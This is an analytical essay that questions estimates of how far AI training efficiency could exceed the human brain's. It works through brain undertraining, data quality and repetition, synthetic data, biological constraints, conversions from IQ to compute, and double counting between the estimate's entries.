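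Counting only language, a person receives fewer than 10^9 words by the age of 20. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper limit on what a child hears at about a million words a month, or 2 × 10^8 words by that age. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a range of 30 million to 400 million words by the same age.

Estimates based on vision are higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggests in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022) that each fixation of the eyes could count as a training example, which gives 5 to 10 billion examples in a lifetime. Beren calculates that a person who sees 60 frames a second for 80 years sees 2.5 billion images, but this leaves out the frame rate. There are 2.5 billion seconds in 80 years, so the total should be 1.5 × 10^11 images.

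Raw sensory data gives far higher figures. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates of about 10^7 bits a second from the retina and 10^9 from all the senses. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through vision alone, as much as all the text on the internet. An online calculation, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, counts every sense at five bytes per token and reaches about 3 × 10^16 tokens by age 30, which its author presents as a high upper bound. That would give the brain about 300 tokens per synapse, and the gain from correcting its undertraining would disappear.

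The best reply to these figures is that most sensory input is redundant. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, gives the example of someone staring at a screen in a room, where each moment is almost entirely predictable from the one before. People who are blind or deaf also often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be hard to explain if the number of bits mattered much. These are good reasons to reject 3 × 10^16, but they don't justify going all the way back to 10^9. Gwern also notes that an image seems to contain about as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a person saw one image's worth of new information every ten seconds, 30 years of vision would still amount to 10^10 tokens or more.

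The brain replays memories during sleep. Participants in another online discussion, *Do humans really learn from little data*, concluded that this replay adds training steps but no new data points, like repeated passes over the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which language models could train on the same data up to four times with almost no loss of value, after which the benefit fell quickly. If replay worked equally well, it could raise the brain's effective data to perhaps 4 × 10^9. But the smaller model could repeat its data too, and would then need only about 2 × 10^9 distinct points to match the brain as originally counted.

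A reasonable high case is 10^11 data points, or a hundred a second. The brain's excess loss is then 0.349, and the optimal model that matches it has 11 billion parameters and trains on 7.9 × 10^11 data points, using 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The gain is 3.1 OOMs, or 2.7 with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

Even this is too generous, because the calculation increases the brain's compute along with its data. Sending 10^11 data points through 10^14 synapses would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 60 times the lifetime figure. The brain could stay within 10^24 FLOP only if each data point involved about one synapse in 60. In that case, the brain wastes less compute than the formula implies, and the saving from 10^24 to 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP is only 19x, or 1.3 OOMs.

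| Data points | What counts as one | Gain if the brain uses 6ND FLOP | Gain if it uses 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^8 | A word heard by age 20 | 5.2 OOMs | 6.2 OOMs |
| 10^9 | A second | 4.7 OOMs | 4.9 OOMs |
| 10^10 | A fixation of the eyes | 3.9 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs |
| 10^11 | A hundredth of a second | 3.1 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs |

The last column is the one to use with the rest of the headroom estimate, because both are based on 10^24 FLOP for the brain. In that column, a hundredfold error in the data count changes the gain by 3.6 OOMs. At about 500 data points a second, there is no gain.

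### Evolution as earlier training

Another objection is that evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years. A lifetime of experience might therefore be more like fine-tuning a model that has already learned from a huge amount of data than training one from scratch.

But the genome's 10^9 bits are too few for evolution to have set the synapses individually. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound on the brain's storage of about 5 × 10^14 bits (10^14 synapses at about 5 bits each), which is about 500,000 times the genome's size. Evolution could have passed on the brain's layout, its learning rules and some instincts, but not a set of trained weights.

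Evolution therefore supplied something closer to a good learning algorithm than to extra data. It would show up in the formula as better constants, with the 10^9 data points unchanged. An estimate that adds evolution's data to D should also add the compute evolution used, which would raise the baseline far above 10^24 FLOP.

### Whether the formula describes a brain

Taken literally, the formula gives absurd results for people. A human would be only as capable as a language model with 255 million parameters. Chinchilla, which used the same compute as a brain and had a much lower loss, would have been far beyond human ability in 2022. The brain must be getting more from its data or its synapses than a transformer would.

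Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's optimal scaling might be completely different from a transformer's. Their estimate could still hold if the brain followed a formula of the same form with better constants. The gain would then depend only on the exponents and on how the brain's excess loss divides between size and data. If the brain were equally better than a transformer in both respects, the size term would still be under 1% of the total and the gain would still be 4.7 OOMs.

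If instead the brain's advantage is that it learns more from each data point, most of the gain disappears. We can estimate what remains from the assumption that ASARA, trained with 10^28 FLOP, matches a human expert. By the original formula, an optimal language model with that budget has an excess loss of 0.054. To match that through better use of data alone, the brain would need a data term of 0.047 instead of 1.240, as if each second of experience were worth about 120,000 tokens. The size term would then be 13% of the excess loss, and correcting the undertraining would save only 7x, or 0.9 OOMs. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the saving is about 3x. This calculation is crude because ASARA would not use 2022 algorithms, but it puts the gain at or below the bottom of the 10x to 100,000x range.

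So the kind of advantage the brain has matters a great deal. Beren describes the same two possibilities. The brain may be far from the optimal curve because it lacks data, or it may be on a different, more data-efficient curve, which Beren thinks is more likely. People can seek out the experiences they need, and on many tasks they learn from fewer examples than machines. Evolution would also have strongly favored data-efficient learning if data was the main constraint.

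Gwern doubts some of this. Children who are free to choose what they learn from will watch the same video hundreds of times, and neural networks look about as data-efficient as people when both start from similar knowledge. Gwern proposes that the brain can generalise from little data because it is enormous, provided it also learns in large, rough steps. If so, a smaller network would lose this ability, which the undertraining calculation assumes it would keep. Gwern rates the proposal as unlikely to be right, and nobody has yet trained a network of that size in that way. Hinton offers some small-scale evidence for the same idea. In the AIhub interview he describes training a network with roughly half a billion parameters on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, which is about as many parameters per example as the brain has, and says that it works. But he did not measure whether a smaller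 network with more data would have needed less compute.

The brain's size suggests that the size term is well above 0.007 for a brain, and that shrinking the network would save much less than 4.7 OOMs. A longer childhood is dangerous, since an animal may die before it reproduces. This could explain why brains didn't evolve to learn from more data, but not why they have so many synapses. By the formula, a brain with a hundredth of the synapses and the same experience would have an excess loss of 1.274 instead of 1.247, which is about 2% higher. Beren puts the brain's share of the body's energy at about 25%, and an animal that could save most of that for so small an increase in loss would usually be better off. Gwern points out that children can recover remarkably well after losing half their brain, which is some evidence that the brain has synapses to spare. But if most of the synapses were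 as useless as the formula implies, natural selection would probably have removed them.

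## Better data against more data

Correcting the brain's undertraining takes about 3 × 10^12 data points, 3,000 times what a person gets in a lifetime. Davidson and Houlden also list two gains from making each data point more useful, 3x to 10x for data more relevant to the job and 3x to 300x for data of higher quality. Multiplying the high estimates for all three gains therefore assumes that a developer could have 3,000 times as much data and also make each point 3,000 times (10 × 300) as useful.

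### Relevance and quality

Davidson and Houlden define relevance and quality as separate entries. Relevance is the share of an expert's time that goes into learning the job, and quality is how well the material teaches during that time. Suppose only 250 hours of a 1,000-hour course are relevant to a student's future work. Cutting the other 750 hours gives a 4x gain, and teaching the remaining 250 hours twice as well raises the total gain to 8x.

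Relevance and quality overlap when people estimate quality. Davidson and Houlden's example of high-quality data is material from an outstanding communicator, and much of a communicator's work is deciding what to leave out. A student who had taken both versions of the course would say the good teacher was 8x better, and that 8x would already include the gain from relevance. Multiplying "relevance, 4x" by "quality, 8x" to get 32x therefore counts relevance twice. An AI that chooses training examples for how much they teach about AI research would likewise drop the irrelevant poetry and the badly written tutorials in a single step.

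This overlap can't be larger than the relevance entry, which is 0.5 to 1 OOM. In the worst case, the two entries together are worth 3x to 300x instead of 9x to 3,000x. The relevance entry may also be too high even without the overlap, because it treats everything outside focussed study as worthless. For example, someone who studied history at school was also learning to read and follow an argument.

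The 3x for relevance comes from studying 24 hours a day instead of 8. Taken literally, this isn't an efficiency gain, because a model that trains for three times as long uses three times the compute and sees three times the data, and the undertraining entry already covers more data. The 3x is valid only as a saving of the compute that the estimate counts for the brain during hours when it isn't learning the job.

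That saving is smaller if sleep helps to consolidate what the expert studied. With eight hours of study and eight of useful sleep a day, the gain is 1.5x. The forecaster also has to avoid counting the saving twice. By the Chinchilla formula, counting only the 3.3 × 10^8 seconds of study as data raises the undertraining gain by about 0.9 OOMs. A forecaster who counts data this way, or counts only the words a person hears, has already excluded the nights and can't claim another 3x for them.

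### When the gains multiply exactly

Suppose each improved data point is worth q ordinary ones. The loss formula becomes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for a law of this kind, in which the effective amount of data is the actual amount, D, times a function of its quality. For a classifier trained on examples with a fraction η of the labels wrong at random, the function is (1 − 2η)^2. If 10% of the labels are wrong, each example is worth 0.64 clean ones.

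If one improved data point is worth q ordinary ones regardless of the amount of data, a model that needs D ordinary points to reach some loss needs only D/q improved ones. Training compute is 6ND, so it also falls by a factor of q, whatever the loss or the model size N. The quality gain therefore multiplies exactly with the undertraining gain. For example, a q of 300 and an undertraining gain of 47,000x give a combined gain of 14 million, or 7.1 OOMs.

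To get the full gain from better data at a fixed budget, the developer also has to train a larger model on fewer data points. When q is 300, the best model for the brain's budget has 430 billion parameters instead of 33 billion, and trains on 2.3 × 10^11 data points instead of 3 × 10^12. A developer who improved the data but kept the old model size and number of data points would gain only 42x.

### When quality falls with quantity

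In practice, quality probably does depend on quantity. The 300x is a guess about replacing one lifetime of experience, or 10^9 points, with the best possible material. There are only so many outstanding explanations of any subject, and a developer who needs thousands of times more data has to accept worse ones. A simple way to represent this is:

q = q₀ × (D/10^9)^−0.3

The exponent of −0.3 is illustrative. With q₀ = 300, the average point is worth 300 ordinary ones in a set of 10^9 points, but only about 27 in a set of 3 × 10^12. If the average point were worth 3 ordinary ones in the smaller set, it would be worth about 0.27 in the larger one, and the developer would do better with ordinary data.

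The developer can partly offset this by training a larger model on fewer, better points. On the same budget, the best choice is now 360 billion parameters and 2.8 × 10^11 points, each worth 55 ordinary ones. The gain over ordinary data is 50x. The table gives the results for other exponents.

| Exponent | Value of a point in a set of 3 × 10^12 | Best number of points | Value of a point in that set | Gain in compute |
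|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 2.3 × 10^11 | 300 | 300x |
| −0.1 | 135 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 170 | 170x |
| −0.3 | 27 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 55 | 50x |
| −0.5 | 5.5 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 18 | 13x |

The gain also shrinks as the budget grows. On ASARA's budget of 10^28 FLOP, the best run with an exponent of −0.3 has 1.3 × 10^14 data points, each worth about 9 ordinary ones, and the gain is 8x. So a forecaster who estimates the gain from data quality at the scale of a human lifetime could overstate its value to a frontier developer by more than an order of magnitude.

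### Filtered and repeated data

Experiments on filtering show the same trade-off. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions, using either a pool of 128 million pairs from the web or only the 10% of those pairs whose captions best fitted the images. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on filtered data scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times and had little left to learn from it.

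The best amount of filtering also changed with the budget. With a different filter and a budget of 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% of the pool worked best. With 640 million samples, the loosest setting, which kept 40%, beat the stricter ones.

The crossover point doesn't carry over directly to language models. These image models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues note that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool. The training recipe matters too. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares strictly filtered web text with a larger collection that contains it. At the largest budget, the filtered text gave clearly better results once the researchers adjusted weight decay to the amount of repetition.

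For repeated text, the usual starting point is the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023 in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data. Each extra pass over the text adds less to this amount, and, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, no number of passes can take it above a ceiling. In the notation of Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the formula is:

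Effective data = D × [1 + R(1 − e^(−r/R))]

Here r is the number of extra passes and R is the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the original data. Muennighoff and colleagues treated R as a constant. Qin and colleagues tested this with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text. They extended the text by either repeating it or having a small language model paraphrase it. In both cases, R fell as the models and their data grew. The table gives R at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, calculated from their fitted formula.

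| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion | 11x | 18x |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4x | 0.7x |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 140 billion | 1.5x | 0.03x |

The cause is mainly the amount of data. If the amount of fresh text stays the same, the fitted ceiling for repetition hardly changes with model size, and the ceiling for paraphrasing rises slightly. Unlimited repetition makes 1 billion tokens worth about 12 billion, but makes 12 billion worth only about 60 billion. The multiplier therefore falls from 12x to 5x, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.36. Its closeness to −0.3 is a coincidence, and the uncertainty in the fit is wide, but the fit still shows that the data gain shrinks steadily as the amount of data grows.

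Ordinary scaling laws don't capture this effect. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that their predictions were poor for mixtures that repeated the best data more often, and that the errors grew with compute. A forecaster who measures the benefit of better data in small runs and assumes it stays the same in larger ones would probably make the same mistake.

### Learning more from the same data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* has the most useful measurements of how separate gains combine when data is fixed. The researchers used 200 million tokens of web text and measured data efficiency, which is how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

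The standard recipe was to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Repetition helped at first, but after too many passes the model overfitted. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75. The researchers gave no separate multipliers for repetition and size, because both were part of the baseline.

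The regularised recipe used stronger weight decay and tuned the learning rate and number of passes to each model size. Its estimated limit for ever larger models was 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many 300-million-parameter models gave an estimated limit of 3.27, and averaging those of many ever larger models gave 3.17.

| Recipe | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (repetition and larger models) | 3.75 | 1x |
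| Regularised, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | about 1.56x |
| Regularised, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29x |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | about 3.67x |
| Unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17x |

The published multipliers are 2.29x and 5.17x. The other two are estimates from the curve L = 1.96 + 1.79 × m^−0.24, where m is the amount of data relative to 200 million tokens. Its floor and exponent are within the ranges that the researchers fitted, and it comes within about 1% of both published multipliers.

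In these results, the gains from model size and ensembling are close to independent, so they roughly multiply. Relative to the regularised model with 300 million parameters, unlimited size alone gives 1.46x and ensembling alone gives 2.36x. Their product is 3.45x, and the two together give 3.29x. The difference is within the noise, since the estimated limits moved by up to 0.02 between random seeds, and an error of that size changes a multiplier by about 6%.

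A forecaster could still overestimate the combined gain from the same table by multiplying 2.29x for the regularised recipe by 3.67x for the ensemble. The result is 8.4x, far above the 5.17x for everything together, because the models in the ensemble were already regularised and both figures include the gain from regularisation.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the combined recipe remained about five times as data-efficient as the standard one, as we would expect if q were constant. But they allowed unlimited compute each time, so data was always the constraint. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much these techniques would help a developer with plenty of data and a fixed budget. The techniques also require extra compute. The best ensemble that the researchers actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters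 each, and its data-efficiency gain was 3.75x. These data multipliers can't be included in a list of compute gains without adjustment.

The multiplier was much larger when the researchers continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, against 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. The researchers count this as a multiplier of 17.5x, but the larger run used settings from earlier work. Reducing the batch size alone raised the single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so some of the 17.5x comes from better tuning.

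### Data that AI produces

A developer whose AI writes the training data might avoid dilution, since there is no obvious reason the trillionth lesson must be worse than the first. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends this view. It distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data, where coverage means whether the data includes a skill at all.

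Forethought concedes that past improvements in quality mostly drew on what people already knew. Developers filtered the web, paid experts for demonstrations and built training tasks out of existing software. These methods raise data quality towards a "human-quality ceiling", the best that people have produced. Forethought thinks AI can exceed this ceiling because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already write tasks that they couldn't complete themselves, and a model that succeeds at one through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) produces an example above the ceiling. AI could also think for a long time about each demonstration it writes.

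Forethought thinks passing the ceiling would slow each further step but wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. Two successive stages that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. This argument is about speed, though, and doesn't cover how good data could become on a fixed budget, which the 3x to 300x range describes.

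Forethought also says that the amount of data can't keep growing by orders of magnitude while compute stays fixed. That fits with treating the undertraining gain as a one-time rebalancing of data and model size.

The evidence on AI-written data is mixed. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) again used 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. A stronger outside model rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. At 32 rewrites, data efficiency reached 1.48x and had almost levelled off. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens but helped only as much as 96 million more real tokens would have, so each was worth about 0.03 real tokens. A better method, which inserted generated reasoning between the parts of each document, reached 1.80x, or about 0.07 real tokens for each synthetic one.

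Kim and colleagues also tested whether synthetic data adds to the gain from ensembling. Rewriting lowered the ensemble's limit by at least 0.12. Self-distillation, in which a model trains on text generated by an earlier copy of itself, considerably improved a single model but not an ensemble. The limit was 3.32 for an ensemble of self-distilled models and 3.31 for an ordinary ensemble. Separate entries for "self-generated data" and "ensembling" would therefore count much of the same gain twice.

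The most encouraging results come from Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Their compute budget included generating the synthetic data. In one experiment, they used 5 billion tokens of text to train a rewriter the same size as the final model. The only outside help was 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model. Models trained on ordinary text alone began to overfit when the budget allowed more than three passes over it. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on ordinary text at every model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. As the budget grew, the best share of rewrites for the largest model rose from 13% to 71%.

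This shows that a model can produce useful training data from text it has already seen. It doesn't show that a model can produce data better than the best human-written text, because the rewriting model was restating what people had written.

In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 10^22 FLOP, with 32% of the data rewritten. Its average error across 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 without rewrites. Qin and colleagues had projected that paraphrasing would stop helping at about 7 billion parameters. But the rewriter in this experiment had used ten times as much training compute as the new model, and had learned from code that was scarce in the natural text. Code accounts for a third of the average improvement, while the error on one large collection of English web text barely changed. Some of the gain was therefore knowledge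 that the rewriter had acquired using its own, earlier training compute.

Generating data also takes compute. Roberts and colleagues count 2N FLOP for a rewriter with N parameters to read each token and 2N to write its replacement. Training a model of the same size takes 6N per token, so a rewritten token takes 10N in total, 67% more than an ordinary one. If an AI thought carefully and wrote 100 tokens of reasoning for every token it kept, generating the data would take about 200N per kept token, and a 300x quality gain would shrink to about 9x. Using the same data in ten training runs would bring the gain back up to about 70x.

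## Freedom from biology: four factors that may share one source

The remaining four gains concern how the learner works. Davidson and Houlden put their combined size at 2 to 5.5 OOMs. All four could be parts of the same thing, a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Whether they overlap depends on what each one changes and on the unit used to measure it.

| Gain | What changes | Unit of the gain | What it may repeat |
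|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constraints, 3–100x | Wiring, weight sharing, learning rule | Time, energy, memory and compute | Undertraining, fundamental improvements |
| Human variation, 3–10x | Genes that affect intelligence | IQ points, converted into compute | Larger scale, fundamental improvements |
| Fundamental improvements, 3–30x | The learning algorithm | Compute, by guesswork | Physical constraints, human variation, data |
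| Coordination, 3–10x | Communication between workers | A team's output | The extra labour from ASARA |

### Physical constraints

A short life is the most obvious biological limit on learning, but the undertraining gain already covers it. Davidson and Houlden's entry for physical constraints excludes lifespan and covers slow signals, the lack of weight sharing, and local updates, so the two entries don't overlap as written. But someone asked to guess the value of escaping biology might well include the gain from longer training, and the ranges came partly from such guesses.

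Slow signals mostly make the brain use more time and energy. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, communication uses four fifths of the energy spent in the human cortex, and wiring becomes harder as brains grow. But a brain that performed the same operations ten times faster would use the same number of FLOP. The model also accounts for speed elsewhere, because ASARA thinks 30 times as fast as a human. Faster signals improve learning per FLOP only if they allow designs that a brain couldn't use.

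The evidence about weight sharing is better. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about edges in one corner is used everywhere. A brain can't do this exactly. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) explains that distant synapses would have to keep identical values, and there is no known mechanism for copying weights between them. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) notes that on a computer, weight sharing also saves memory and communication between processors. Those savings don't reduce FLOP, since a network with separate weights performs as many operations per image. Weight sharing saves FLOP because the network learns more from the same images.

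More data can partly replace weight sharing. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (Pogodin et al., 2021) compared convolutional networks with locally connected ones, which have the same connections but separate weights at each position. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the convolutional network classified 88.3% of test images correctly and the locally connected one 80.9%. Training the locally connected network on 16 shifted copies of each image raised its accuracy to 85.0%, closing over half the gap with roughly 16 times the compute.

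This suggests that a developer with plenty of data would gain less from weight sharing. But Pogodin and colleagues didn't give the convolutional network the 16 copies, so they didn't measure whether weight sharing still helps when the extra data is there. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, trained both kinds of network on randomly shifted images:

| Largest shift in training | Separate weights | Shared weights | Difference |
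|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 67.1% | 2.4 points |
| 10% of the image | 72.4% | 74.9% | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 73.2% | 77.3% | 4.2 points |
| 30% | 72.0% | 77.4% | 5.4 points |

In these CIFAR-10 results, the advantage of weight sharing grew as the data became more varied. On the easier MNIST images of handwritten digits, shifts of up to 10% halved the advantage, from 0.25 to 0.12 percentage points. The results are measured in percentage points, not efficiency multipliers, so we can't tell from them whether the gains are substitutes or complements. But they give little reason to deduct anything for overlap between weight sharing and data.

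A better reason for a deduction is that brains may come close to sharing weights anyway. Pogodin and colleagues propose a sleep-like phase in which sideways connections give groups of neurons the same input, and a local learning rule pulls their weights towards the group's average. The locally connected network reached 87.4%, less than a point below the convolutional one, when this phase followed every batch of images, but only 82.0% when it followed every 100 batches. The researchers averaged the weights directly in these runs to save time, and the mechanism is still only a proposal about how the brain works. A brain also uses the same synapses for each successive word it hears, which is a kind of sharing across time.

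Local updates could be a more serious handicap. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts them all. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) found no strictly local rule that matches it on the full ImageNet photo collection or at the scale of GPT models. One method that avoids backpropagation reached 26.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.2% for a standard network. Predictive coding, in which parts of the network predict one another's activity and learn from the errors, matched backpropagation on small images but took about 100 times the compute.

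That figure happens to equal the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, but it measures the computation needed to simulate one candidate rule on digital chips. Nobody knows which rule the brain uses. If the brain can broadcast errors to distant synapses, its handicap could be tiny. The Weight Mirror method, which sends errors back through separate connections that learn to match the forward ones, had an ImageNet error of 30.2%, compared with 30.1% for backpropagation.

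Replacing local updates also changes the learning algorithm, so anyone who estimates how much better the best algorithm could be than the brain's will include this change unless told to leave it out.

### Converting IQ points into compute

The entry for human variation assumes that doubling the compute of a human lifetime adds about 30 IQ points, so 100 points are worth 10x as much compute. The entry may therefore really be a gain from scale, which doesn't count as software.

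Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* shows how one can arrive at a figure near 30 IQ points per doubling of compute. One standard deviation (SD) of brain volume is about 12%, so a brain ten times the average size is about 20 SDs above the mean. People whose brains are 1 SD larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. If compute is proportional to brain size, ten times the compute would add about 6 SDs, or 90 points, which is 27 points per doubling.

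The correlation is probably weaker than 0.3. The largest meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), covers more than 26,000 people. It reports a correlation of 0.24 and evidence that selective reporting inflated even that estimate. A weaker correlation means fewer IQ points per doubling, so 100 points correspond to more compute.

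| Basis | IQ points per doubling of compute | Compute equivalent of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 30 | 10x |
| Brain size, correlation 0.3 | 27 | 12x |
| Brain size, correlation 0.24 | 22 | 23x |
| Redwood Research, with data growing alongside brain size | 14 | 170x |
| Redwood Research's overall guess for AI | 5 | 360,000x |

Neuron counts would give a different estimate. tickybob's *How wide is human level intelligence* puts the standard deviation of cortical neuron counts at 10% to 17%. If neuron count has a correlation of 0.24 with IQ, a 100-point IQ difference would correspond to a 14x to 78x difference in neuron count.

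The same correlation, 0.24, means that brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in human IQ, so most of that variation is not a matter of scale. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* also estimates the genetic correlation between brain volume and intelligence at 0.24, so most of the genes that raise IQ don't do so by making the brain bigger. Davidson and Houlden use compute as a unit for the gain, which is legitimate if the conversion is right.

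But a conversion based on brain size conflicts with the undertraining estimate. The brain has so many synapses relative to its data that, under the Chinchilla formula, doubling them would lower its excess loss by only about 0.1%. The IQ conversion implies that the same doubling would add 22 to 30 points. So either the brain is probably less undertrained than the largest gain on the list requires, or its size is a poor guide to what an IQ point is worth.

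Once a developer has corrected the undertraining, extra compute goes into both size and data, and the lower rows of the table matter more. Redwood Research's guess for AI comes largely from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which had the equivalent of 10 to 30 times the compute. GPT-4 did about 1 SD better on exams taken by humans, with gains from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus. At the overall guess of 1.2 SDs per OOM, 100 IQ points are worth 5.6 OOMs, slightly more than the high estimates for all four gains combined.

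That figure is too high for a developer who only wants a more capable model, because Redwood Research assumes some of the compute goes into running more copies at higher speed. The figure also relies on extrapolating from exams to abilities no human has had. Still, the entry for variation could be too small, even after accounting for any overlap.

### Variation and fundamental improvements

Human variation may overlap with the other entries, depending on its cause. Beren's *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes that human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, yet human abilities differ enormously. Beren considers several explanations. Harmful mutations might make neural signals noisier. People's brains might differ in their fine wiring, which amounts to having a better or worse algorithm. Or small differences in loss might have a large effect on which tasks a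 person can do.

Each explanation affects the list differently. Digital hardware already avoids noisy signals, so removing the noise would repeat the gain from escaping physical constraints. Better wiring would repeat the gain from fundamental improvements. If the differences in loss are small, they may be worth little compute, even if the differences in IQ scores look large. Beren favours a mixture of harmful mutations and small differences in loss. On the mutation account, the gains would also end once the harmful mutations were gone, because there would be no more changes "of the same kinds" to make.

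Davidson and Houlden could avoid the overlap by defining the entries more narrowly. Human variation would cover only improvements that some people already have in part, physical constraints would cover only those that neurons can't implement, and fundamental improvements would cover the rest. Without such definitions, a reviewer who thinks the best algorithm would be 30x better than the brain's might include in that 30x a 3x gain already counted under human variation. Multiplying the entries would count the 3x twice and give 90x instead of 30x.

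Fundamental improvements can also duplicate the gains from better data. If AI builds knowledge directly into a program, the program needs less good training data, so improving the data helps less. Brains may already have some of this advantage. Frank describes theories in which evolution gives infants core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or wiring that makes them learn about these things quickly.

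### Coordination

Coordination raises what a team can do, while the other factors on the list affect how efficiently one learner turns compute into ability. If 1,000 copies of an AI each study a different book and pool what they learn, they save time and all end up with the same knowledge, but learning from each book still takes as much compute as it would without pooling.

The estimate depends on whether it compares the training of individuals or of teams. Davidson and Houlden compare single learners, and because a human expert takes 10^24 FLOP to train and ASARA takes 10^28, they put ASARA 4 OOMs behind. But after training ASARA once, a company can run a million researchers' worth of copies, while training a million human experts takes 10^30 FLOP. By that measure, ASARA is already 2 OOMs more efficient than people.

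Coordination does belong in a forecast of AI research, and Redwood Research counts it as labour. Its estimate that AI researchers would work 50 times as fast as humans includes a factor of 2 for better coordination. Davidson and Houlden's own model suggests a way to convert such gains into training efficiency, since it assumes that doubling training efficiency helps research as much as quadrupling the number of parallel workers. A 10x gain in a team's output is then worth only about 3x in training efficiency, and a 3x gain about 1.7x. This reduces the coordination entry from 0.5–1 OOM to about 0.25–0.5.

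If fundamental improvements also include everything in the entry for human variation, the total for the four gains falls from 2–5.5 OOMs to 1.25–4. If fundamental improvements and physical constraints overlap completely as well, the total falls to 0.75–2.5. These are the largest deductions the overlaps could justify, and they don't account for the possibility that 100 IQ points are worth far more than 10x.

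### Advantages that AI already has

AI already uses backpropagation and weight sharing, and developers balance model size against data. ASARA would presumably do the same, yet Davidson and Houlden estimate that it would be 4 OOMs less efficient than the brain. They then count the same advantages as gains beyond the brain's efficiency, which looks like double counting.

Suppose the brain has advantages worth 8 OOMs that AI lacks, and AI has advantages worth 4 OOMs that the brain lacks. Relative to a learner with neither, the brain is at 8 and AI is at 4, so AI trails by 4. A system with both sets of advantages is at 12, 4 above the brain and 8 above AI. The gaps from AI to the brain and from the brain to the combined system add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the sum is correct.

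More generally, if the brain-only advantages are worth B and the AI-only advantages are worth A, the two steps are B − A and A. They add up to B, the advantages AI lacks. A forecaster who added A directly to AI's present level would count it twice, because that level already includes A. In the example, this mistake would put AI at 8, level with the brain, even though nothing had improved.

The sum requires the brain-only advantages to be very large. Undertraining and physical constraints have middle estimates of 3 and 1.25 OOMs. If AI already has both advantages and still trails the brain by 4 OOMs, the brain must be ahead by 8.25 OOMs in everything else, a factor of more than 100 million. At the high estimates of 5 and 2 OOMs, the brain must be ahead by 11 OOMs.

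Some advantage of this kind probably exists, since people learn many things from far less data than AI needs. But learning from less data doesn't necessarily take less compute. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one participant expected human-like learning to need more compute than current methods.

A reader who finds an 11-OOM brain-only advantage implausible has to revise another assumption. ASARA may need much less than 10^28 FLOP, which would shrink the gap to the brain. Alternatively, correcting undertraining or escaping physical constraints may be worth less than the high estimates. Either change lowers total headroom.

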